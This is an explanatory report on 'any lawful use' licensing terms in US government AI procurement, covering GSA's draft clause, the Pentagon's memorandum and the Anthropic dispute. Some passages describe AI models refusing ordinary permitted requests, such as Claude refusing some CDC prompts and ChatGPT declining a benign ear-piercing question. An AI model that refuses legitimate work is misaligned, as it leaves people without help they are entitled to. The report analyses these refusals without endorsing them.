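# "Any lawful use" terms in US government contracts for AI

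## How the US government buys AI and whose terms apply

An "any lawful use" term is a contract term that lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits, even if the vendor's own rules forbid it. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the US government use. It included such a term in a draft clause for civilian agencies in March 2026 and removed it in the June revision. In January 2026, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, called the Department of War in official documents from 2026) ordered that all its AI contracts include the same term, and it still demands it.

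A vendor's rules are usually set out in a usage policy, a contractual list of things customers may not do with the system. When the customer is a government, the policy can restrict government activities. For example, Anthropic, which makes the large language model (LLM) Claude, barred its military users from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

### Where a limit on use can sit

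A usage policy is only one way a vendor can limit how its AI is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes three layers of limits on Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and a model trained this way may decline some requests. Second, the company runs filters around the commercial version, using separate software that detects activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes. Third, customers accept a usage policy when they sign up.

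A contract term can remove the usage policy on paper because the policy is only a contractual promise. The court called the Pentagon's version "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the military does with the model. Filters keep working until someone switches them off or reconfigures them, so a contract can only oblige the vendor to do that work. Training is even harder to undo, since the developer has to retrain the model or supply another one. GSA's March draft banned refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies" but expressly did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior).

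How much each layer matters depends on which version of a model an agency has. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. No filter enforced the two prohibitions that remained.

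In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. An "any lawful use" term would not by itself have got those prompts answered, because someone would still have had to change the system.

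### Direct contracts, resellers and built-in models

Agencies sometimes buy AI directly from its developer, which can then bargain over the usage policy it wrote. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. GSA also makes government-wide deals with technology companies through its OneGov program. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal with a Maryland firm that gives agencies discounts on licenses and pilots through September 2028.

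Agencies do much of their buying through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), GSA's standing catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. When an agency orders a product from the catalog, the seller may be a reseller rather than the developer. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, described buying through resellers as common in a memorandum to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He warned that what an agency can learn about a model bought this way, and what it can get changed, depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate through the reseller.

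An agency can also get an LLM as one component of a product it buys, such as a document tool or a data platform. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Defense contractors include Claude in products they sell to the government, or use it to build them.

A developer whose model reaches an agency through a reseller or inside another product may therefore have signed nothing with the government. Its contract is with the reseller or the platform company, while the government's is with the prime contractor, the firm that takes the order. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined a "Service Provider" as a company that supplies, operates or licenses the AI system "but is not a party to the contract," and made the prime contractor answerable for that company's compliance. According to the law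 firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), a contractor using someone else's AI would have to secure the government's rights from that vendor, at whatever tier it sat. Because a reseller cannot grant rights it does not hold, its realistic choices if the developer refuses are to withdraw the product or risk a breach.

### The terms that decide whose rules prevail

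The default rules favor the vendor. GSA's regulations use the term "commercial supplier agreements" for the standard terms a vendor offers the public, including terms of service and the license agreements people click through when they install software. Schedule contracts typically include such terms, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Under the government-wide purchasing rules, according to Venable, an official must obtain a waiver before using terms that depart from customary commercial practice. The firm also asked what authority GSA had to impose its draft on a program built around commercial terms.

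Two passages in a contract mostly determine whether the vendor's usage policy applies. The *license grant* sets out what the buyer may do with the AI system; in the March draft, it covered use "for any lawful Government purpose." The *order-of-precedence clause* determines which document prevails when the contract and the vendor's terms conflict. Under the clause in force since October 2026, GSA's text prevails over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

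A precedence clause overrides a usage policy only where the policy conflicts with the contract, and the scope of the license grant largely determines how much they conflict. If the grant covers every lawful purpose, nearly any prohibition on a lawful use contradicts it and is overridden. If the grant covers only the work described in the order, the vendor has a much better argument that its prohibitions still apply.

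*Flowdown* is a contractor's duty to pass a contract term on to its subcontractors or suppliers. For example, a company selling an agency a chatbot under the October clause must put the clause into its contracts with subcontractors that handle government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the broad flowdown duty in GSA's June draft reached developers, operators and integrators who might not be party to the prime contract.

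The *contracting officer*, the official authorized to sign and amend contracts for the government, puts these terms into a contract. For instance, a GSA contracting officer may add a new clause to an existing contract if the contractor receives appropriate consideration (something of value in return).

On the Schedule, though, vendors bargain individually less than this suggests, and one that objects to a clause is in practice deciding whether to stay in the catalog. GSA updates the catalog through numbered "refreshes" and sends every contractor the same "mass modification" to accept. For the March draft, it planned to give them 60 days to do so. Contracting officers can in theory grant exceptions, but Venable reported that they often refuse, and that if a contractor doesn't accept, GSA may reject the contractor's own requests for changes or decline to extend its contract. In an earlier dispute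 over the contractor vaccine mandate, GSA threatened to stop companies from receiving new orders until they accepted.

### Class deviations and rulemaking

The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets purchasing rules for the whole federal government, and GSA has its own supplement to it. A *class deviation* is an agency's approved departure from these regulations that affects "more than one contract action" (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Class deviations*). At most civilian agencies, the agency head or a designee can authorize one. GSA's AI clause is a class deviation that contracting officers could use as soon as GSA issued it and had to use from October 19, 2026.

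Notice-and-comment rulemaking is slower and more public. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes comments, and then issues a final rule that becomes part of the regulations. Agencies that expect to need a deviation permanently are supposed to propose a change to the regulations where appropriate. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, put deviations first in the overhaul of the agency's regulations that produced the AI clause. Formal rulemaking, with a full comment period, is to follow (Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

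GSA asked for comments on the AI clause before issuing it. It circulated the March draft through the comment process for Schedule refreshes, which is not traditional rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out. GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register, but as a request for feedback ahead of "deviation and/or formal rulemaking" (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). In October the dates of the formal process were still unknown, according to K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Vendors benefited when GSA quickly narrowed the license, but another deviation could widen it again before any formal rule exists.

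### The policy GSA was carrying out

The March draft implemented Executive Order 14319, which has little to do with lawful use. President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "unbiased AI principles." The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these requirements. If a vendor fails to comply and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning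 the system.

The order objects to refusals that treat people unequally. One of its examples is a model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. The order does not address what customers may use a model for, and it allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing things like the model's standing instructions and test results. It still binds agencies, as *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) noted, although GSA has removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause in force.

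Vought's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued in April 2025, before the order, told agencies to favor American-made AI, to avoid dependence on a single vendor, and to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without consent. It also asked agencies to scope their licensing rights "based on the intended use of AI." That guidance is hard to reconcile with a license for every lawful purpose, though an agency that intends to use AI broadly could perhaps read it as allowing one.

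The same memorandum makes agencies responsible for dealing with risky uses. Their contracts must support the safeguards that a companion memorandum, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. The executive branch sets these limits for itself and can revise them.

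The December 2025 memorandum, which carries out the executive order, comes closest to addressing vendors' restrictions. Vought told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them an LLM: the acceptable use policy (another name for the usage policy), technical summaries called model, system or data cards, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency needs more, it can ask which kinds of output the vendor's filters block. Agencies are meant to read the usage policy, but the memorandum does not direct them to override it, and neither does the April purchasing memorandum or the executive order.

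Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which helps explain why GSA published its draft on March 6. The draft's neutrality requirements come directly from the order, but its license for "any lawful Government purpose" does not come from any of these documents. Venable connected the license to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which involved the same condition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts on January 9, under a separate military strategy. The December memorandum's requirements do not apply to national security systems.

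## The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal, July 2025 to March 5, 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon was still buying AI on terms that left Anthropic's prohibitions in place. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each award but did not promise to spend that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools.

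Anthropic described its award as a prototype "other transaction agreement." Congress lets the Pentagon make such agreements outside most ordinary purchasing regulations, which gives the two sides more room to negotiate terms. In its announcement, the company listed "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude was suitable for national security work. Seven months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to exclude the company over two restrictions in those policies.

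### The two restrictions

Anthropic had already been loosening its rules for particular agencies. Its *Usage Policy* allowed it to agree to different restrictions with some government customers. For example, according to *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military activity. Under this arrangement Anthropic decided which lawful uses to allow each agency, whereas an "any lawful use" term removes that choice.

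Every version of the military's policy kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its March lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had never tested Claude for either use.

In February, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the scope of the bans in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. Partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, fell outside that description. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

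He didn't say how much surveillance counts as "mass," but he gave an example. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Because buying the records is legal, a contract limited only by the law could allow this use, which Anthropic's ban was meant to prevent.

The Pentagon had worked with these bans for about two years without treating them as a security problem. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The companies whose platforms the Pentagon used to access Claude had also agreed to the policy.

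### The request over GenAI.mil

The disagreement began with talks in fall 2025 about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must remove all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to replace them with a provision allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." This would have freed the whole supply chain from Anthropic's usage policy, including the platform companies that had accepted it.

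Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, discussed the bans by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei argued, based on Claude's training and testing, that the model was not safe for either banned use. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Michael asked the company to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases."

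According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to the bans. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, Michael's objection has some merit, since an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have had to wait for a company's answer. A flat ban would have avoided the call, but it would not have allowed any exceptions.

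By late February, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*.

### The January 9 memorandum

Hegseth made the term department-wide policy during these talks, in a six-page memorandum to senior leaders dated January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about speed. For example, Hegseth wanted vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he wanted GenAI.mil to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models.

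The contract instruction is on the fifth page, in a paragraph about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language" into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured."

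That wording seems to cover much more than direct contracts with developers. If the Pentagon buys a data platform that includes a language model, the platform contract is arguably one through which it procures AI services, so the term could also apply to the model's developer. Hegseth made no exception for existing contracts or particular uses, and he didn't say who would decide whether a disputed use was lawful.

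He also left others to write the contract language. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a law firm's February commentary, noted that the Pentagon had not yet published the wording. A vendor outside the negotiations therefore couldn't tell how the standard clause would affect the rest of its terms of service, such as its right to suspend a customer.

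The commentary took Hegseth to mean that usage policies should impose no constraints "beyond those imposed by statute." The memorandum's word, "lawful," is broader, since the Constitution and binding regulations are also law. The distinction matters because the Pentagon itself sets some of the rules on military AI. In the same memorandum, Hegseth told officials to align existing AI policy guidance with his directions and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. A vendor that gave up its usage policy could not count on those rules staying the same.

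In the same paragraph, Hegseth also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful responses, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. This demand is separate from the one about usage policies, since a model could pass any such benchmark and still come with a restrictive policy, but Hegseth presented both as a rejection of "idealism."

The Pentagon has since issued standard language on truthfulness and neutrality under the 2025 executive order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates from October 2026 that set out which documents vendors must provide. Buying offices may tailor these templates to the context and risk of each purchase, but the "any lawful use" instruction has no such allowance.

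Some accounts date the demand later and give it a different cause. The Congressional Research Service (2026), relying on press reports, linked it to the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. By its account, Anthropic asked about the military's use of Claude, and Pentagon officials began to worry that the company might try to limit other missions. They then asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes."

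The operation cannot have prompted the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, because neither side disputes that the demand came first, in the fall. But the operation may have hardened the Pentagon's position. Michael complained in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a military software vendor questioning Claude's use in an operation. According to the court, Amodei had told the Pentagon before it imposed any penalties that Anthropic did not object to that use.

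### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He also said many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses."

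Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures if it refused. One was to designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and to bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services. Congress passed that law in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War (Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026).

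Accounts differ on what the Pentagon would have compelled Anthropic to do. According to Heck, the company would have had to supply Claude without the restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs. Lifting the restrictions would only have changed a contract, while tailoring the model could have required Anthropic to train a new one.

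The two threats also contradicted each other. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic only by maintaining that its products endangered military systems, and could compel it only by maintaining that the military needed them. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory," and the court later made much the same point. Hegseth had said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or insecure. But the threats did not need to be consistent to put pressure on Anthropic, because either would have harmed the company more than losing one customer.

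Amodei published his refusal on February 26. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, because mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier and offered to keep Claude available during a transition, on the terms Anthropic had already proposed.

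### The February 27 directive and GSA's response

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump directed every federal agency in a Truth Social post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

The Pentagon objected to a vendor adding any limits of its own on what the military may do. Limits in a usage policy apply in addition to the Constitution, so Trump misdescribed the contract dispute when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution."

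Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He repeated that the military must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and ordered the supply chain risk designation. He also forbade any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. However, he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

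Trump's directive also led to Anthropic's removal from civilian purchasing, although the company's dispute had been with the military. GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, which had more than $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2025, and from USAi.gov, a site where agencies can test models from different developers for free.

Josh Gruenbaum, commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said Anthropic's OneGov deal was also over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). GSA (2025) had announced that the deal would offer each agency up to a year of Claude for $1.

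GSA did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any civilian contract. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency rejected attempts to "politicize" national security work and would work with AI companies "who fit the bill." Anthropic had refused the military's term, and it lost its main route to civilian customers a week before GSA published a draft lawful-use term of its own. GSA reversed the removal in April, after a court injunction.

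Other civilian agencies moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and State Department staff passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]." NASA ended at least some access to Claude. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had recently used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars, a use that neither of Anthropic's two bans would have affected.

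### The formal designation

The letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was dated March 3 and reached the company on March 4. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a senior defense official confirmed the designation on March 5 and called it "effective immediately."

The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from purchases involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. On that reading, a defense contractor could keep using Claude for the rest of its business.

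Michael had set out the justification in a four-page memorandum on March 2. He wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law." By this reasoning, any vendor whose usage policy forbids a lawful use adds to the risk. Michael also cited the "approval role," the executive's question about an operation, and what he called the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press.

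The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the company's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days and told officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

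## The March 2026 draft for civilian agencies

On March 6, 2026, the day after a defense official confirmed Anthropic's designation, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had drawn up strict rules for civilian AI contracts. *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports*, a Reuters summary carried by The Express Tribune, says companies seeking government business would have to grant an irrevocable license to use their systems for all legal purposes. The Financial Times also reported that the rules mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for military contracts.

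The same day, GSA posted a nine-page draft of a new contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on the page where it announces changes to the Multiple Award Schedule. It gave contractors two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts through its next catalog update, Refresh 31.

### When GSA wrote the draft

The draft can look like a reaction to the designation because it appeared a day later. The law firm Baker Botts noted that both came in the same week and wrote that GSA had turned the Pentagon's demand into "a standard contract term for every AI vendor." Another firm's alert, Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, also presented the dispute as the draft's background.

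But GSA had started earlier. The draft is dated February 2026. *Trump administration drafts AI contract rules requiring companies to license systems*, The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, describes the rules as "drafted over recent months." GSA had originally planned to issue Refresh 31 in February. *Draft*, a summary of those early plans by the consulting firm iQuasar, already lists new AI terms that would follow the president's executive orders and White House guidance.

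So GSA was preparing AI terms before March 5, but it is less clear when the agency decided to include the lawful-use license. The 2025 orders and guidance on buying AI contain no such license, and GSA may have added it after Hegseth's January 9 memorandum. Given these dates, the designation is unlikely to have prompted the draft, but the Pentagon's demand dated from the previous fall and could well have influenced the draft.

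### The license for "any lawful Government purpose"

Paragraph (d)(2) of GSA's draft gives agencies an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose." The license lasts "for the duration of this contract." An agency may operate the system through agreed methods, enter data and receive outputs, let its own staff and contractors use the system, and connect it to other government systems.

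The license was "irrevocable" only in the sense that a vendor could not withdraw it during the contract. It would have ended when the contract did, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) and Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, explain. Some early accounts called the license irrevocable without mentioning this time limit, which made it sound permanent. The government would not have owned the model, because the contractor or its supplier kept "the underlying AI System and base models."

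Even with the time limit, the word would have reduced vendors' leverage. A vendor that can neither see nor block a prohibited use can often still threaten to cut off the customer. Under the draft, it could not have cut off an agency during the contract over a lawful use.

GSA did not define "lawful" or say who would settle a disagreement about it. Vendors would also have had trouble learning enough about an agency's use of their systems to dispute whether it was lawful. Under the draft's "eyes off" rule, a vendor's employees could look at government data, including prompts, outputs and logs, only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The agency would be able to see a record of their access. An agency could relax the rule, but a vendor could not decide by itself to check how the agency was using the system.

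The license also extended further beyond civilian agencies than news reports suggested. GSA defined "Government" as "any entity authorized to obtain procurement services through GSA" under two statutes. Military offices order from the Schedule too, and one of the statutes, 40 U.S.C. § 502, lets state and local governments buy information technology from it. A city that ordered an AI product from the Schedule could therefore have argued that it held the same license as a federal agency.

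### The ban on refusals

Hegseth's January memorandum dealt with vendors' usage policies. GSA's draft also covers the AI system's own behavior. Under its license terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or supplier's "discretionary policies," though this does not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

GSA left "discretionary policies" undefined. The term most naturally refers to policies a vendor chooses, as opposed to restrictions the law imposes on it. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) took the ban to cover filters and other guardrails that go "beyond what applicable law requires" and operate at inference, while the model is answering a request. Baker Botts listed trust-and-safety filters, restrictions on use, and system prompts,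 the standing instructions a model receives with each user's request.

*The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) gives an everyday example of the kind of refusal at issue. Tillipman, who studies procurement law, once asked ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears. ChatGPT refused to answer, probably because its guardrails flagged a question about using needles on a child. If a nurse at a federal clinic had got the same refusal under GSA's draft, the agency could have told the vendor to remove it.

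Tillipman also pointed out that vendors block requests for different reasons. Some refusals are meant to avoid bad publicity, and removing them would not make answers less accurate. Vendors block other requests, such as some medical and legal questions, because they do not trust the model to answer correctly. Removing those refusals could produce confident mistakes, even though the draft also required truthful answers. GSA did not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal or say who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer. A vendor might have met both requirements by letting the model answer and flag uncertainty, as the draft told vendors to ensure their systems did, but this would not have helped when a wrong answer carried no such warning.

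The ban was narrower than some critics said. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told MeriTalk that GSA would be requiring systems to respond "regardless of the risks." Baker Botts wrote that the draft "prohibits vendors from maintaining safety restrictions." But the ban was part of a license for lawful purposes, so a vendor could presumably still block an unlawful request. The draft also required contractors to keep improving how they detected systems that generate "illegal or prohibited content," and to tell the agency within seven days about any change that weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage." GSA evidently expected some guardrails to remain, but under the draft vendors would no longer decide which lawful requests to refuse.

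According to Baker Botts, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in safeguards that GSA would have prohibited. But a safeguard required by law may not be "discretionary" in the draft's sense, and GSA did not say whether foreign law counted. A vendor could also have avoided any conflict by running a separate configuration for US agencies, at some cost.

### Overriding the vendor's terms and reaching its suppliers

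Paragraph (b) gave the clause priority over the contractor's documents. It made the clause part of the contract's "schedule of supplies and services" (the list of what the government is buying), which comes first in GSA's standard ranking of contract documents. It also made the clause override any conflicting "policies, requirements, terms, conditions, or commercial agreements" of the contractor or its AI supplier.

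Crowell & Moring read this as a change that would have displaced even vendor terms the government had already accepted. It was a sharp change from the usual reliance on vendors' standard terms, although Tillipman noted that agencies can insist on broader rights when they buy commercial software. Baker Botts wrote that GSA had worked for a decade to accommodate commercial software terms and was now reversing that work.

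The override would have applied only to GSA's own contract with the seller. If the seller relied on an outside developer (a "Service Provider" in the draft), the agreement between them would have stayed in force. To address this, paragraph (c) made the seller "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause."

Crowell & Moring described the draft as "not a mandatory flowdown," because GSA did not order contractors to copy the clause into their supply agreements. But the firm expected contractors to pass on many of the requirements anyway, since a contractor that is liable for its supplier's conduct has good reason to demand the same promises from the supplier. Tillipman objected that the burden would fall on what might be the smallest company in the chain, but acknowledged GSA's reason for this approach, which was that the clause would achieve little if it bound only the visible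 seller while most of the risk lay with the model's developer.

The draft may also have applied to contractors that were not selling AI. GSA told contracting officers to use the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities," but Letson and colleagues noted that it had not defined the phrase. Paragraph (c) referred to AI that a contractor was "providing or using as part of performance." Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* read the clause as covering both AI that contractors provided and AI that they used. On that reading, a company using an AI coding assistant to write ordinary software for an agency would have been responsible for the assistant's developer.

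### What an agency and a vendor could renegotiate

In paragraph (j) of the draft, GSA allowed the parties to an order to "bilaterally supplement or revise" several parts of the clause, including paragraph (d), which contained both the license and the ban on refusals. An agency and a vendor could therefore have agreed to a narrower license, or to one for every lawful purpose except mass surveillance. GSA was setting a default for each order, whereas Hegseth wanted the term in every military AI contract and made no such allowance in his memorandum.

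If a vendor had attached its usage policy to a quote, paragraph (b) would have overridden the policy wherever the two conflicted. To keep a restriction, the vendor would have had to get the agency to amend paragraph (d). A developer selling through a reseller would not have taken part in that negotiation, because the order would have been between the agency and the reseller.

The agency also had to agree, and Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms rather than negotiate. That seems right for small orders, where a contracting officer gains little from rewriting a clause. A large developer would have had more leverage if the agency badly wanted its product. But every vendor had to accept the whole clause to stay on the Schedule before it could bargain over an order.

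Paragraph (j) also allowed changes to the rules on data ownership, under which the government owned its prompts, the system's outputs, its feedback, and any customized version of a model made for it. By default, vendors could not use government data to train or improve models for other customers. The parties could not revise the neutrality rules or the requirement to use only "American AI Systems." That requirement excluded foreign-made components but left unclear how to classify, for example, a US model trained on data labeled by workers in Kenya. The neutrality rules required "commercial efforts" to keep a system truthful and nonpartisan, and the government could test for this with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Within 30 days of an award, contractors had to disclose whether they had adapted a system to commercial standards or to any "non-U.S. federal government" rules, though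 GSA did not forbid such changes. The Decoder gave the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of such rules, and Gibson Dunn thought the wording also covered US state laws.

### A document tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs

Baker Botts illustrated the supplier problem with the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through the Schedule. The tool relies on another company's model, sending it requests through an API under a click-through agreement that the seller cannot negotiate.

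Suppose VA staff wanted to use the tool for a lawful purpose that the developer's usage policy forbade. Under GSA's draft, the policy would not have limited the VA, because the seller had granted a license for every lawful purpose. But the developer had promised the VA nothing, and its agreement with the seller still included the policy. If the seller allowed the use, the developer could have closed the seller's account, leaving the seller unable to provide a service it had licensed irrevocably. If the seller blocked the use to protect its account, it would have broken the ban on refusals.

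Paragraph (c) would have made the seller responsible for the developer's compliance, but the seller would have had only limited control over refusals. Suppose the model declined to summarize a medical file that described self-harm. The seller could rewrite the system prompt it sends with each request, and that might be enough. It could not turn off a filter on the developer's servers. Only the developer could retrain the model, and GSA did not require anyone to do so.

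The draft made this seller "responsible" for its supplier, but it required contractors to certify only that they had deleted government data at the end of the contract. Baker Botts overstated the requirement when it described the seller as "certifying" that its supplier complied with every provision.

The difference matters under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly bills the government on false grounds can owe three times the damages plus a penalty for each claim, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. Baker Botts argued that every invoice the seller sent while its supplier was out of compliance could count as a false claim, even though the draft did not mention the act. The firm relied on Vought's December 2025 memorandum, which calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment." That memorandum is about the unbiased AI principles, so the argument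 is stronger for a breach of the neutrality rules than for a refused prompt.

According to Gibson Dunn, companies that rely on someone else's AI could confirm that the provider would meet each requirement, keep the AI tool entirely out of government work, or switch to another provider. This seller could not have kept the AI out of its government work, because the AI was the product. It could have switched providers, but the draft required it to give 30 days' notice before adding a new one, and the next developer might well have had a usage policy too.

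Paragraph (j) offered a better solution to the lawful-use problem. The VA and the seller could have agreed that the license covered only the analysis of the VA's documents. The developer's policy would probably have allowed most of that work already, and the developer would not have had to sign anything. The VA would have given up other uses, which it may never have wanted. The seller would still have been responsible for whether the model was American and neutral, because the parties could not change those terms.

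### The CDC's refused prompts

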